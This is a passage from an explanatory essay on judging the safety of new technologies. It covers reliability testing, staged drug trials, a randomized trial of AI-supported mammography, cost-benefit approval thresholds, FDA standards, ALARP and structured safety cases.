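Nobody can guarantee that trials will match real use, so it helps to estimate how much a mismatch could raise the failure rate. Suppose 30,000 trials without a failure have brought the upper bound on the failure rate down to 1 in 10,000, but one real use in 1,000 involves a situation the trials left out. If the system fails every time in that situation, its overall failure rate could be about 11 in 10,000. Another million trials under the original conditions would lower that only to about 10 in 10,000, whereas a handful of trials in the missing situation would expose the problem.

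### After a failure

Testers look for failures so that engineers can fix them, but every fix changes the design. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, worked out how much more testing the repaired system needs. Their example is software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. It could fail in no more than 1 in 1,000 emergencies, a modest target because the reactor had other protection, including a simple backup without software. The utility offered to demonstrate this on a simulator, with the types of emergency, such as a broken pipe, and their details, such as the size and position of the break, chosen at random with the probabilities expected in real operation. About 4,600 simulated emergencies without a failure would give 99 percent confidence that the software met the target.

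Suppose that the software fails in the 1,000th emergency and engineers fix the fault. The regulator's idea was to treat the repaired software as new and set the same test again. This gives no credit for the first 999 successes, which seems cautious, but it also ignores the failure, which is evidence that the developers work badly or that the problem is hard. And if developers can retake the test as often as they like, any software will eventually pass. Software with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 emergencies has a 1 percent chance of passing at each attempt, even if nobody improves it.

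Littlewood and Wright count every emergency, before and after the fix. One failure raises the total needed to support the original claim from 4,602 emergencies to 6,635. Software that failed in the 1,000th emergency must therefore handle another 5,635. A failure in the first would leave 6,634 to handle, while a failure in the 4,602nd would leave 2,033, which is fewer than the original test required.

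They prefer to change the requirement. Being 99 percent confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000 leaves a 1 percent chance that it is higher, with no limit on how much higher. What people want to know is whether the system will work when they need it. If an assessor starts out treating every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after $n$ successes the probability of $m$ more in a row is

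$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

After 4,602 successes, the software's estimated chance of getting through the next 46 emergencies is 99 percent, but its chance of getting through the next 1,000 is only 82 percent. If the regulator requires a given chance of getting through a given number of future emergencies, a failure always makes the next test longer. For example, if the target is 99 percent for the next 46 emergencies and the software fails in the 4,602nd, it must then handle another 4,627.

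Both rules assume that a repair does not reduce the risk, because nobody knows how much of the risk came from the fault that engineers removed. This is harsh on the developers, but the rules also assume that a repair does no damage, when a bad one could make the software far more dangerous. Littlewood and Wright admit that they have no model for this. The result also depends on the assessor's starting beliefs. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, deal with that by calculating the result for a collection of starting beliefs and using the worst result.

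### Software that is "proven in use"

Software already in use elsewhere can have a much longer record than any test programme could produce. To claim less than one failure per million hours with 95 percent confidence, a developer needs three million failure-free hours. One machine would take about 340 years to run that long, but a thousand machines could do it in about four months. The one-in-a-billion limit for aircraft systems would require three billion hours. Engineers call software "proven in use" when they rely on such a record instead of the usual evidence about how its developers built it.

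Ladkin and Littlewood consider a customer who wants to use an existing operating system in a safety-critical product and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours. They doubt that the logs show the system is reliable enough, even though the total looks more than sufficient. An operating system's behaviour can depend on anything that has happened since it started up, so one trial is a complete run from start-up to shutdown. Two runs will hardly ever contain the same inputs with the same timing, and the logs cover a tiny fraction of the possible runs. Counting the hours as failure-free also assumes that someone noticed and recorded every failure, and there may be none in the logs only because nobody was looking for them.

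Reactor shutdown software is better suited to being judged by its track record. It can return to the same starting state after each emergency, so nothing left over from one affects the next. Its record can count as evidence if the chance of failure stays constant, future emergencies have the same mix as past ones, and assessors have ruled out hidden influences such as the GPS signals. Even then, Ladkin and Littlewood think statistics alone are rarely enough and that assessors usually also need to examine the internal design.

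### Exposing people in stages

Trials of an unsafe technology may harm participants, so drug developers start with a few people and increase the number in stages. The first, second and fourth columns below come from *Step 3*, a guide from the US Food and Drug Administration. The third applies the 3/n rule to a side effect that no participant has.

| Phase | Participants | Highest rate still compatible with no cases | Share of drugs that move on |
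|---|---|---|---|
| 1: dosage and immediate side effects | 20 to 100 | 15 to 3 percent | About 70 percent |
| 2: further safety data and early signs of benefit | Up to several hundred | About 1 percent for 300 people | About 33 percent |
| 3: benefit, and less common side effects | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 0.1 percent | 25 to 30 percent |
| 4: monitoring after approval | Several thousand | Below 0.1 percent | |

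Multiplying these shares shows that only about 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter human trials get past Phase 3. All 100 had looked promising enough in animals and in theory for somebody to pay for the trials. The low success rate shows how poorly people predict what a drug will do before they have tried it. It doesn't measure how many drugs are dangerous, since many fail because they don't work or won't sell.

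Regulators approve drugs well before they know about every serious side effect. The European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline on drugs for long-term treatment of conditions that are not life-threatening, anticipates trials with about 1,500 people, at least 100 of whom take the drug for a year. If none of the 100 has a serious reaction, the agency accepts this as reasonable assurance that no more than 3 percent of patients would have one within a year (the 3/n rule with n = 100). Regulators do not expect these trials to characterise reactions that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. The guideline asks for more data when the benefit is small or when healthy people will take the drug.

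Developers can release software in stages too. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called "confidence bootstrapping", in which developers start with limited use, so that little can go wrong while confidence is low. Each safe period helps justify the next expansion. The paper also describes ways to carry evidence over from one version of the software to the next, provided the assessor has grounds to believe the change was an improvement.

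### An opaque system judged by its results

A record without failures is impossible when the harm also occurs without the technology. Some patients have heart attacks during any large drug trial, and some women develop breast cancer soon after a clear mammogram. Researchers therefore need a comparison group, and they assign people to groups at random so that only chance and the technology can explain a difference in harm between the groups.

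Researchers in Sweden did this with an AI system for reading mammograms. Such systems learn from large numbers of earlier images, and nobody can fully explain why they flag a particular image as suspicious. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, 2026). The AI helped to decide whether one or two radiologists should read a mammogram, and helped the radiologists to spot cancers.

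Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it. It correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer in both groups, so the extra detections did not bring more false alarms. According to earlier results from the trial, cited in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do with AI.

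Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused any trouble. The main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that missed them and before the next one, or within two years of the last. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20 percent, and it narrowly did so. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1, which would mean no difference. The confidence interval was wide despite the trial's size because there were only about 175 interval cancers among more than 100,000 women.

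This is good evidence that the AI was at least an adequate substitute for part of the radiologists' work, and obtaining that evidence didn't require anyone to explain how the AI worked. The evidence applies to the system tested, in Swedish screening. A hospital with a later version, different scanners or less experienced radiologists would need some reason to expect the same results.

### Society as the laboratory

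Krohn and Weyer call the introduction of a risky new technology a "real-life experiment". They argue that scientists are unusually free to make mistakes because a laboratory keeps the consequences small. When the experiment takes place in a working power station or on sprayed farmland, the rest of society bears the risk of their mistakes. Safety researchers have an especially awkward problem, because testing a theory about accidents requires the accidents they want to prevent.

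People don't always learn from these experiments, even when the results are clear. After workers at the German company Boehringer developed a severe skin disease, a scientist traced it to dioxin, a by-product of making certain herbicides. The company's engineers found a cleaner process, and in 1957 Boehringer wrote to the other manufacturers about the danger and the remedy. Staff at the American company Dow filed the letter and forgot it. Manufacturers expanded production by the old method as demand grew.

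*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) sets out when experiments with new technologies are acceptable. Van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to assess its benefits and risks. He starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, it may be too entrenched to change. Van de Poel proposes introducing the technology gradually, monitoring its effects and staying ready to change course.

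Medical researchers ask their subjects for informed consent, but van de Poel thinks this rarely works for technology. Requiring everyone's consent would let one person block a reactor that benefits millions, and nobody can fully inform people about unknown risks. He instead adapts the broader principles behind the rules for medical experiments into 16 conditions.

| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
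| Avoiding harm | Use other reasonable ways to learn about the risks first. Monitor the effects while protecting privacy. Be able and willing to adapt or stop. Contain the risks as far as reasonably possible. Scale up deliberately. Keep the arrangements flexible and avoid getting locked in to the technology. Do not undermine resilience. |
| Doing good | Have reasonable grounds to expect social benefits. Make clear who is responsible for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment. |
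| Respecting autonomy | Inform the people affected. Get approval from democratically legitimate bodies. Let the people affected influence the experiment. Let them withdraw. |
| Justice | Leave vulnerable people out, or give them extra protection or a particular benefit. Share the hazards and benefits fairly. Make sure that harm is reversible or, failing that, compensate for it. |

Van de Poel regards these conditions as duties that stronger moral reasons can override, and does not want them used as a checklist. Some are hardest to meet for the technologies that worry people most. For example, a patient can leave a drug trial, but someone who lives beside a reactor can withdraw only by moving.

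Other philosophers question whether "experiment" is the right word. According to *Editors' Overview*, the introduction to a collection of papers, Hansson wants to keep experiments distinct from mere observation, and Kroes argues that "control" loses its usual meaning when a whole society is under study. The distinction matters in practice because people can be exposed to a new technology without anyone learning from it. The Swedish researchers could attribute a difference in detection to the AI because they had chosen at random which women would get it. A hospital that buys the system for everyone takes much the same risk with its patients but learns far less.

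## The case for comparing costs and benefits

People with advanced pancreatic cancer have little time to wait for better evidence about a new drug. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) cites a 2013 estimate that about 1 percent of those diagnosed at the last stage survived five years. If a regulator approves a useless drug, these patients suffer its side effects for nothing, but if it rejects one that works, many die sooner than they had to. Rejecting a working drug does much less harm when the disease is mild, yet regulators have usually demanded the same strength of evidence for mild and deadly diseases.

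Advocates of cost-benefit comparison argue that refusing a technology is also a decision, and that it harms people even when nobody can identify them. Since no option is free of risk, they ask whether people would be better off with the technology or without it. They therefore reject any standard of evidence that stays the same regardless of what is at stake.

### When to adopt

Suppose that a technology is either sound or harmful and nobody is sure which. Compared with going without it, a sound version brings a benefit $B$ and a harmful one causes a loss $H$. If $p$ is the probability that it is harmful, the expected result of adopting it is

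$$(1-p)B - pH.$$

Refusing it gives zero, so adopting is better when $(1-p)B$ is greater than $pH$, which means

$$p < \frac{B}{B+H}.$$

An alarm for lorry drivers who drift out of their lane might save ten lives a year if it works, but distract drivers and cause two deaths a year if the design is bad. It is worth adopting even if the design is probably bad, as long as the probability of that is below 10/12, or 83 percent. A device that steers the lorry itself might also save ten lives a year, but kill 990 people a year if it is flawed. It is worth adopting only if the probability of a flaw is below 10/1,000, or 1 percent.

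The same formula can be extremely strict. If a technology would save ten people but a flawed version could kill ten million, the chance of a flaw would have to be below about one in a million. Hardly any developer could honestly claim to be that sure, so a cost-benefit analyst would reject the technology as firmly as an advocate of proof would.

The stakes also determine how much testing is worth doing. Suppose that assessors start out thinking that sound and harmful are equally likely, that a sound version never fails, and that a harmful one fails once in 100 uses. The alarm needs no trials at all, because 50 percent is already below 83 percent. The steering device needs odds of 99 to 1 in its favour, and each trial without a failure multiplies the odds by 1/0.99. It therefore needs $n$ such trials, where

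$$0.99^n < \frac{1}{99},$$

which gives 458. If a flawed version would kill ten times as many people, the number rises only to about 690. What makes testing expensive is a harmful version that seldom fails. At one failure in 10,000 uses, the original steering device would need about 46,000 trials.

The formula simplifies a good deal, since it leaves out technologies that are partly sound and the option of waiting for more evidence. It also requires values for $B$ and $H$, which no experiment can supply on its own.

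### Who decides how much evidence is enough?

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Rudner (1953) argued that every scientific conclusion depends on a value judgement. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so scientists must decide when it is strong enough to accept one, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Anyone checking whether a drug contains a lethal amount of poison should want more evidence than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever explicitly asked themselves that question. Philosophers now call this the problem of "inductive risk".

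Rudner thought that scientists would still have to judge whether their evidence was good enough even if they only reported how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. A scientist who reports a probability of 90 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90 percent, and must have decided that the evidence for that figure was strong enough.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, defended the reply with an example about polio vaccine. A laboratory tests a sample for live virus and finds none. Whether that is enough evidence depends on what the vaccine is for, because it might justify inoculating pet monkeys but not children. A laboratory that simply accepts or rejects the batch will serve either the doctor or the vet badly, but if it gives them both a probability, each can make the right decision. Jeffrey added that scientists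 should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he counted Rudner's point among the most serious difficulties for his own view, and admitted that real science looks different, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations without attaching a probability to them.

A safety regulator needs more than a probability, because it must approve or refuse a technology, usually for a stated use. Somebody therefore has to weigh false approvals against false rejections, and the philosophers disagree mainly about whether that person is the scientist. Jeffrey's division of labour lets people who dispute the values still use the estimate, but in practice the estimate is hard to separate from the values. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, the published version of the 2015 paper, note that the choices of patients, control group and follow-up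 period all affect the balance between false approvals and false rejections. Scientists make most of those choices before they have a probability to report.

### The risks people already accept

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed using society's past behaviour to find out which risks it considers worthwhile, a method economists call revealed preferences. He compared the deaths per hour of exposure from activities such as skiing, flying and using electricity with rough measures of their benefits in money. He concluded that people accept risks about a thousand times greater from activities they choose than from those imposed on them. He also found that the accepted risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could carry eight times the risk.

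Starr wanted to use such figures to judge new technologies. He counted about four deaths a year for each conventional million-kilowatt power station and took this as a criterion for nuclear power, assuming that society had already balanced the costs and benefits of electricity. His argument depends mostly on that assumption, but people may put up with a risk because they have never heard of it or cannot escape it, and their past behaviour cannot show why they did.

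In 1978, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and to say what level of risk would be acceptable. The participants thought most of the current risks were too high, which counts against Starr's idea that society has reached a balance it is content with. They saw little connection between the activities' current risks and their benefits, but they accepted higher risks when they thought the benefits were greater. Their answers also depended on other features of the risk, such as how new and poorly understood it was and how likely an accident was to kill.

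These expressed preferences also have weaknesses. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and participants gave up nothing by saying that a risk should be lower. Still, they accepted that greater benefits can justify greater risks. They disagreed with Starr's use of existing risks as the standard.

Wildavsky, the advocate of trial and error, also argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that the same things often cause harm and prevent it, as a vaccine does, so a society that bans whatever carries a risk loses protection. It also loses wealth and knowledge that people need to cope with unforeseen dangers. His argument gives analysts a reason to count more than the immediate benefit in $B$, but it provides no way to estimate how much more, and a vague appeal to future knowledge could justify almost any technology.

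### A false-approval rate for each disease

Drug approval offers the most detailed attempt to put numbers on $B$ and $H$. Trial designers normally allow a drug that does nothing a 2.5 percent chance of passing, and recruit enough patients to give an effective drug about an 80 percent chance. Montazerhodjat and Lo note that medicine borrowed these figures from other industries, particularly manufacturing. Regulators have thus been judging cancer drugs by a standard meant for products more like Rudner's belt buckles, where a mistake does less harm.

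Their alternative is to choose the trial that causes the least expected harm to patients, counting four kinds of harm. Approving a useless drug exposes future patients to side effects, and rejecting an effective one leaves them with the disease. The trial itself harms the participants who take the drug if it is useless, and delays treatment for everyone else if it is effective. These last two harms increase with the size of the trial.

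To measure the harm of the disease, they used American health statistics from 2010:

$$\text{severity} = \frac{\text{deaths} + \text{years lived with disability}}{\text{deaths} + \text{people with the disease}}.$$

In the statistics, a year of terminal cancer without medication counts as 0.519 years lived with disability, and a year of mild anaemia as 0.005. The economists' formula gives 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. To estimate the harm done by a useless drug, they applied the same formula to the adverse effects of medical treatment in general and got 0.07.

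In the adoption threshold, $B$ is the severity of the disease and $H$ is 0.07. For pancreatic cancer, the threshold is $0.71/(0.71+0.07)$, or 91 percent, so a regulator should approve a drug that probably doesn't work as long as the probability that it is useless is below 91 percent. For prostate cancer, the threshold is 42 percent. The second column of the table below applies this formula to the severities in the 2015 paper, and the other figures come from the paper.

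| Disease | Highest acceptable probability that the drug is useless | Best chance of approval for a useless drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 91 percent | 27.9 percent | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 88 percent | 16.6 percent | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 87 percent | 14.6 percent | 1,373 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 72 percent | 5.1 percent | 1,845 |
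| Ischaemic heart disease | 63 percent | 3.3 percent | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 42 percent | 1.3 percent | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 42 percent | 1.2 percent | 2,414 |

Isakov and colleagues later gave ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. In the 2015 calculations, the usual 2.5 percent threshold was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lenient for the other five. But for every disease except pancreatic cancer, the best trial was larger than a conventional one with an 85 percent chance of detecting an effective drug. For nearly every disease, the best trial had a more than 98 percent chance of detecting an effective drug, because missing one does so much harm.

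The results depend heavily on the share of candidate drugs that work, which the economists assumed to be half. If 60 percent of pancreatic cancer drugs worked, the best false-approval rate would rise from 27.9 to 51.2 percent. If only 30 percent worked, the same formula would give about 19 percent for a trial of the same size. The harm figure of 0.07 is also an average across all of medicine, and a toxic cancer drug could easily do more damage than that. The figure covers only harm to health, not the money that patients and insurers spend on useless drugs.

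If half of all candidate drugs are effective, a false-approval rate of 27.9 percent would make about 22 percent of approved drugs useless. Doctors would not know which ones, and companies might change what they submit. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) considers a company that pays $C$ for a trial and earns $R$ if the regulator approves the drug. If a useless drug's chance of approval is greater than $C/R$, submitting useless drugs becomes profitable, and nearly all approved drugs could be useless. The paper recommends setting that chance at about $C/4R$.

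*Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) puts the cost of a trial at $200 million and the profit from an approved but useless drug at up to $800 million. With a 2.5 percent chance of approval, a company could expect to earn at most $20 million from a useless drug, far less than the cost of the trial. With a 27.9 percent chance, it could expect up to $223 million, enough to make the trial worth running. This is a serious objection to loosening the threshold for any drug that would sell well. The objection is weaker for drugs with small markets, and the paper suggests that the FDA might loosen its standard for those.

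### What the FDA requires in 2026

The FDA has become more lenient, though not disease by disease. It used to expect two successful trials as a rule. In February 2026 two of its senior officials at the time announced that the default would be one trial together with confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory work on how the drug acts or data on a related disease (Prasad and Makary, in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). A useless drug passes one trial 2.5 percent of the time, or 250 times in 10,000. It passes two independent trials

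$$0.025 \times 0.025 = 0.000625$$

of the time, or about 6 times in 10,000. By the measure of the 2015 paper, two trials were too strict for all 25 diseases, including the mildest. They also made false rejections more common, because an effective drug with a 90 percent chance of passing each trial has only an 81 percent chance of passing both.

Prasad and Makary say a single large trial costs $30 million to $150 million. They argue that biologists now understand drugs well enough for other evidence to replace the second trial, and that two badly designed trials can mislead as easily as one. Their main example is imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 based on blood counts. Its effect on deaths later became visible in national statistics.

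One famous success does not show how often such confidence is justified, and most drugs that look promising before human trials fail in them. Two good trials are more informative than one, although a second trial cannot rescue a bad design. The officials can still demand a second trial, for instance when it is unclear exactly how a drug works or when the first trial measured only a short-term or indirect sign of benefit.

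The new default changed practice only to a limited degree, because approval on one trial was already common. The law has allowed it since 1997, and more than half of the 49 new medicines that reached the American market in 2020 had only one pivotal trial behind them, BioPharma Dive reported. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 approvals most often rested on one study. Cancer and rare-disease drugs were already approved on a single trial, so the change should mostly affect drugs for common conditions, where the case for leniency is often weaker. *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (2024) gives the example of high blood pressure, for which doctors already have many drugs and patients lose little if a regulator wrongly rejects another.

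In June the FDA issued draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), that widens the circumstances in which one trial should be enough to show effectiveness. The guidance is non-binding, and the comment period closed in September. The European Medicines Agency accepts a single trial only if the result is "exceptionally compelling", and its leaders argued in September against making one trial a rigid default, according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*.

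Another FDA draft, from January, comes closer to what Isakov and colleagues want. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) explains that the draft would let a company, in some settings and with the FDA's agreement, justify a trial without holding it to a fixed false-approval rate. The company would instead have to show how the trial would perform across a wide range of possible situations. This would allow a threshold suited to the disease, but someone would still have to judge how bad each error is. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest asking a board of patients, perhaps joined by doctors, companies and others, and leaving the final decision to the FDA.

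### Rules for engineers

Few engineers calculate $B$ and $H$ for every bolt and valve. In Britain, the law requires them to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The classic statement of this test comes from a 1949 court case about a miner killed when an unsupported section of underground roadway collapsed. Under this test, an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

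Suppose a factory could install a £3 million barrier that would prevent an expected 0.3 deaths over its lifetime, and the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million. The benefit is then £600,000, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the barrier because it costs five times as much. Under ALARP, to avoid installing it, the factory must show that five times is grossly disproportionate. If the regulator sets the threshold at ten times, the factory has to install the barrier. British law sets no fixed ratio, and regulators expect a higher one where the risk is greater. The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces the law in most workplaces, also regards some risks as intolerable in nearly all circumstances, whatever the benefits. Its guideline limits are a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public.

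ALARP depends on reasonable estimates of where the risk lies. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes a system that fails if one component fails, or if its software and the software's mechanical backup both fail. The component's failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and the backup's is 1 in 100. Engineers commonly enter an absurdly low figure for software, such as 1 in $10^{31}$, which makes the component seem the only thing worth improving. But if the evidence supports a software failure rate no better than 1 in 100, the software and its backup will fail together about once in 10,000 times, assuming that their failures are independent. That is ten times the risk from the component, so a factory that improved only the component would have spent its money in the wrong place.

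France has used a simpler rule for railways and metros, called *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"). A new system must be at least as safe overall as comparable systems already in service, so engineers can accept more accidents of one kind in return for fewer of another. A driverless metro might trap more passengers in its doors, for example, but still qualify because it has fewer collisions. Nobody has to put a price on a life, and the public can easily understand the rule.

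The French rule compares risks but ignores costs and benefits. It therefore allows a new train to keep an old hazard that engineers could remove for almost nothing, which ALARP would forbid. It can also reject a system that would save lives. For example, a cheap new railway might have 1.2 deaths per billion passenger-kilometres, where existing lines have 1. The rule would reject it for being more dangerous than those lines. But suppose half of its passengers would otherwise take an existing line and half would drive, at 5 deaths per billion kilometres. The new railway would then reduce deaths from 6 to 2.4 for every two billion kilometres they travel.

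### Consent, fairness and the price of a life

Hansson objects that cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses as if they all fell on one person. People may reasonably accept a risk for their own benefit, but that does not entitle others to impose the risk on them just because strangers would gain more than those people would lose.

Consent would solve the problem if people could give it individually. Patients can consent to a risky drug if they understand what is known about it, which is one reason cost-benefit reasoning is so persuasive in medicine. But as van de Poel pointed out, the neighbours of a reactor cannot each have a veto. Defenders of comparison add that refusing a technology also exposes people to risk without their consent. Nobody asked the F-16 pilots who died before the Air Force installed Auto GCAS whether they agreed to wait. This is a fair objection to treating refusal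 as neutral, but many people think it worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one, and a plain sum of deaths counts the two equally.

The objection about distribution holds even when everyone agrees on the numbers. Suppose a chemical plant brings a million customers £10 each and imposes losses worth £50,000 on each of 100 neighbours. The gains come to £10 million and the losses to £5 million, so the plant passes the cost-benefit test. Economists have traditionally defended such results by arguing that the customers could compensate the neighbours and still come out ahead. But this doesn't help the neighbours unless they are actually paid. An analyst can require the payment, or give extra weight to losses that fall on a few people or on the poor. Either way, the comparison then depends on a view about fairness, which the analyst should state.

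Hansson proposes instead that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for instance, but most of them gain from a system in which everybody may drive. The neighbours of the chemical plant would have a complaint under this test unless they too gained from the plant, or from similar plants elsewhere. Applying the test still requires comparing risks and benefits, but for each person instead of for the total. This is much harder to calculate, and the test gives less guidance when a technology would help most people greatly and leave a few slightly worse off.

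Comparing costs and benefits also involves putting a price on lives, which many people find offensive. The usual method is to estimate what people pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. That figure is not the value of any particular person's life. The standard defence is that every limited budget puts a price on lives anyway. An agency that spends £50 million to prevent one death, while declining to prevent others at £1 million each, lets people die whom it could have saved with the same money.

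This defence is a better argument for consistency in spending than for any particular price. How much people will pay also depends on their wealth, so regulators usually apply one average figure to everybody to avoid valuing the rich more highly. The difficulty remains when money is left out. In the drug-approval calculations, 200 years of mild anaemia count as much as one death. Hansson would regard that as a moral claim that needs defending, and the people affected might well reject it.

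## The case for one structured argument that combines the evidence

A cost-benefit comparison needs an estimate of how often a technology will do harm, and for a new machine, one kind of evidence is usually not enough to make that estimate. A proof can cover the machine's software but not the wear on its motor. Bench tests can cover the motor, but only under the conditions the testers thought to try. Evidence of what people do with the machine comes last, because it requires real use. Engineers in several dangerous industries therefore combine the evidence in a structured argument called a safety case, which other people then check for flaws.

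The argument should be written down mainly because evidence needs interpreting. Littlewood and Wright's reactor software had to handle thousands of simulated emergencies, but those runs would provide little evidence that the software was safe if the simulator modelled the physics of a broken pipe incorrectly. Nobody could discover that error from the test log, but if the developers have written down why they trust the simulator, a reviewer can challenge their reasons.

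Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) hold in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone is enough only for everyday risks. For critical systems, they want developers to understand almost completely how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. They call the evidence and arguments that justify confidence in this understanding an "assurance case", which can also cover security or reliability.

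### Claims, arguments and evidence

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is true or false. Evidence, such as a proof or a test log, establishes facts. An argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

Writers tend to leave out the argument that links the evidence to the claim. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise a published template that gives evidence but no argument for its claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Even if a model fails a set of hacking exercises, the writer still has to explain why that means it could not help with a real attack.

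Suppose a company invents a pump that lets patients press a button to give themselves a painkiller after surgery. Each press delivers 1 milligram, and more than 8 milligrams in an hour is an overdose. The company's main claim is that the pump will cause an overdose in fewer than 1 in 10,000 treatments on adult surgical wards. The company divides this claim into three smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
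|---|---|---|
| The software never orders more than 6 milligrams in an hour | A proof that covers every possible sequence of button presses | The pump's clock runs fast, so its "hour" is too short |
| The mechanism delivers over 2 milligrams an hour more than the software orders in fewer than 1 in 20,000 treatments | 60,000 simulated treatments on a test bench, with no such excess | Conditions on the ward differ from those on the bench |
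| Staff fit a cartridge of a stronger drug in fewer than 1 in 20,000 treatments | Monitoring of 60,000 treatments in hospitals, with no such mistake | Nurses don't notice or report the mistake |

The argument is that if the software orders at most 6 milligrams, the mechanism adds at most 2 and the cartridge is the right one, the patient receives at most 8. An overdose therefore requires at least one of these conditions to fail. The proof rules out the first failure, as long as its assumptions hold, and the 3/n rule gives a limit for each of the others:

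$$0 + \frac{1}{20{,}000} + \frac{1}{20{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}.$$

Adding the limits is valid even if the two failures tend to happen together. But the method used to set each limit can be wrong 5 percent of the time, so the chance that at least one limit is wrong may be as high as 10 percent, and the company can claim only 90 percent confidence in the total. To claim 95 percent, it would need about 74,000 clean results in each set instead of 60,000.

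A reviewer might now ask what happens if a nurse puts the pump on a high shelf. Gravity could draw the drug down the tube while the motor is off. The proof does not cover this because the flow doesn't come from a software command, and the 60,000 bench runs don't cover it either if the pump was always level with the patient's arm. The company would have to add a valve that stops the flow and then repeat the tests at different heights.

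The company cannot have the hospital records until hospitals use the pump, so its first safety case has to cover a narrower use, perhaps a few wards where a second nurse checks every cartridge. It can ask to expand that use as the records accumulate. If nurses report two wrong cartridges in the first 5,000 treatments, the third claim is probably false, and the company might redesign the connector so that only the right cartridge fits.

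Safety engineers often draw such arguments as diagrams. In Goal Structuring Notation, which Tim Kelly set out in a 1999 thesis at the University of York, claims appear as boxes called "goals". Lines lead down from each goal to the smaller goals that support it, and finally to circles that refer to the evidence. A small diamond under a goal means nobody has supported it yet. Feakins and colleagues cite 2014 evidence that three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in this notation. The diagrams make missing evidence easy to spot, although a neat diagram can make a weak argument look complete.

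### Independent evidence and shared flaws

A company can also support a single claim with several kinds of evidence, in the hope that one will expose what another misses. Suppose 1,000 of every 10,000 pump designs have a dangerous flaw. A bench test misses 1 flaw in 10, and an expert inspection misses 1 in 20. If the misses are independent, only 1 flaw in 200 gets past both checks, or 5 of the 1,000 flawed designs.

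Now suppose the testers and inspectors relied on the same technical drawing, and an error in it hides 20 of the 1,000 flaws from both groups. They still miss about 5 of the other 980, so about 25 flawed designs get through. A third check that misses 1 flaw in 10 would reduce the 5 to less than 1, but if it relied on the same drawing, it would still miss the 20. Measuring a real pump would be more useful than another check based on the drawing, even if the measurements were fairly crude.

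Experience with software suggests that shared flaws are common. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 people separately wrote a program from the same specification. The researchers ran each version on a million inputs. Most versions were very reliable, but several failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Different programmers had found the same parts of the problem hard.

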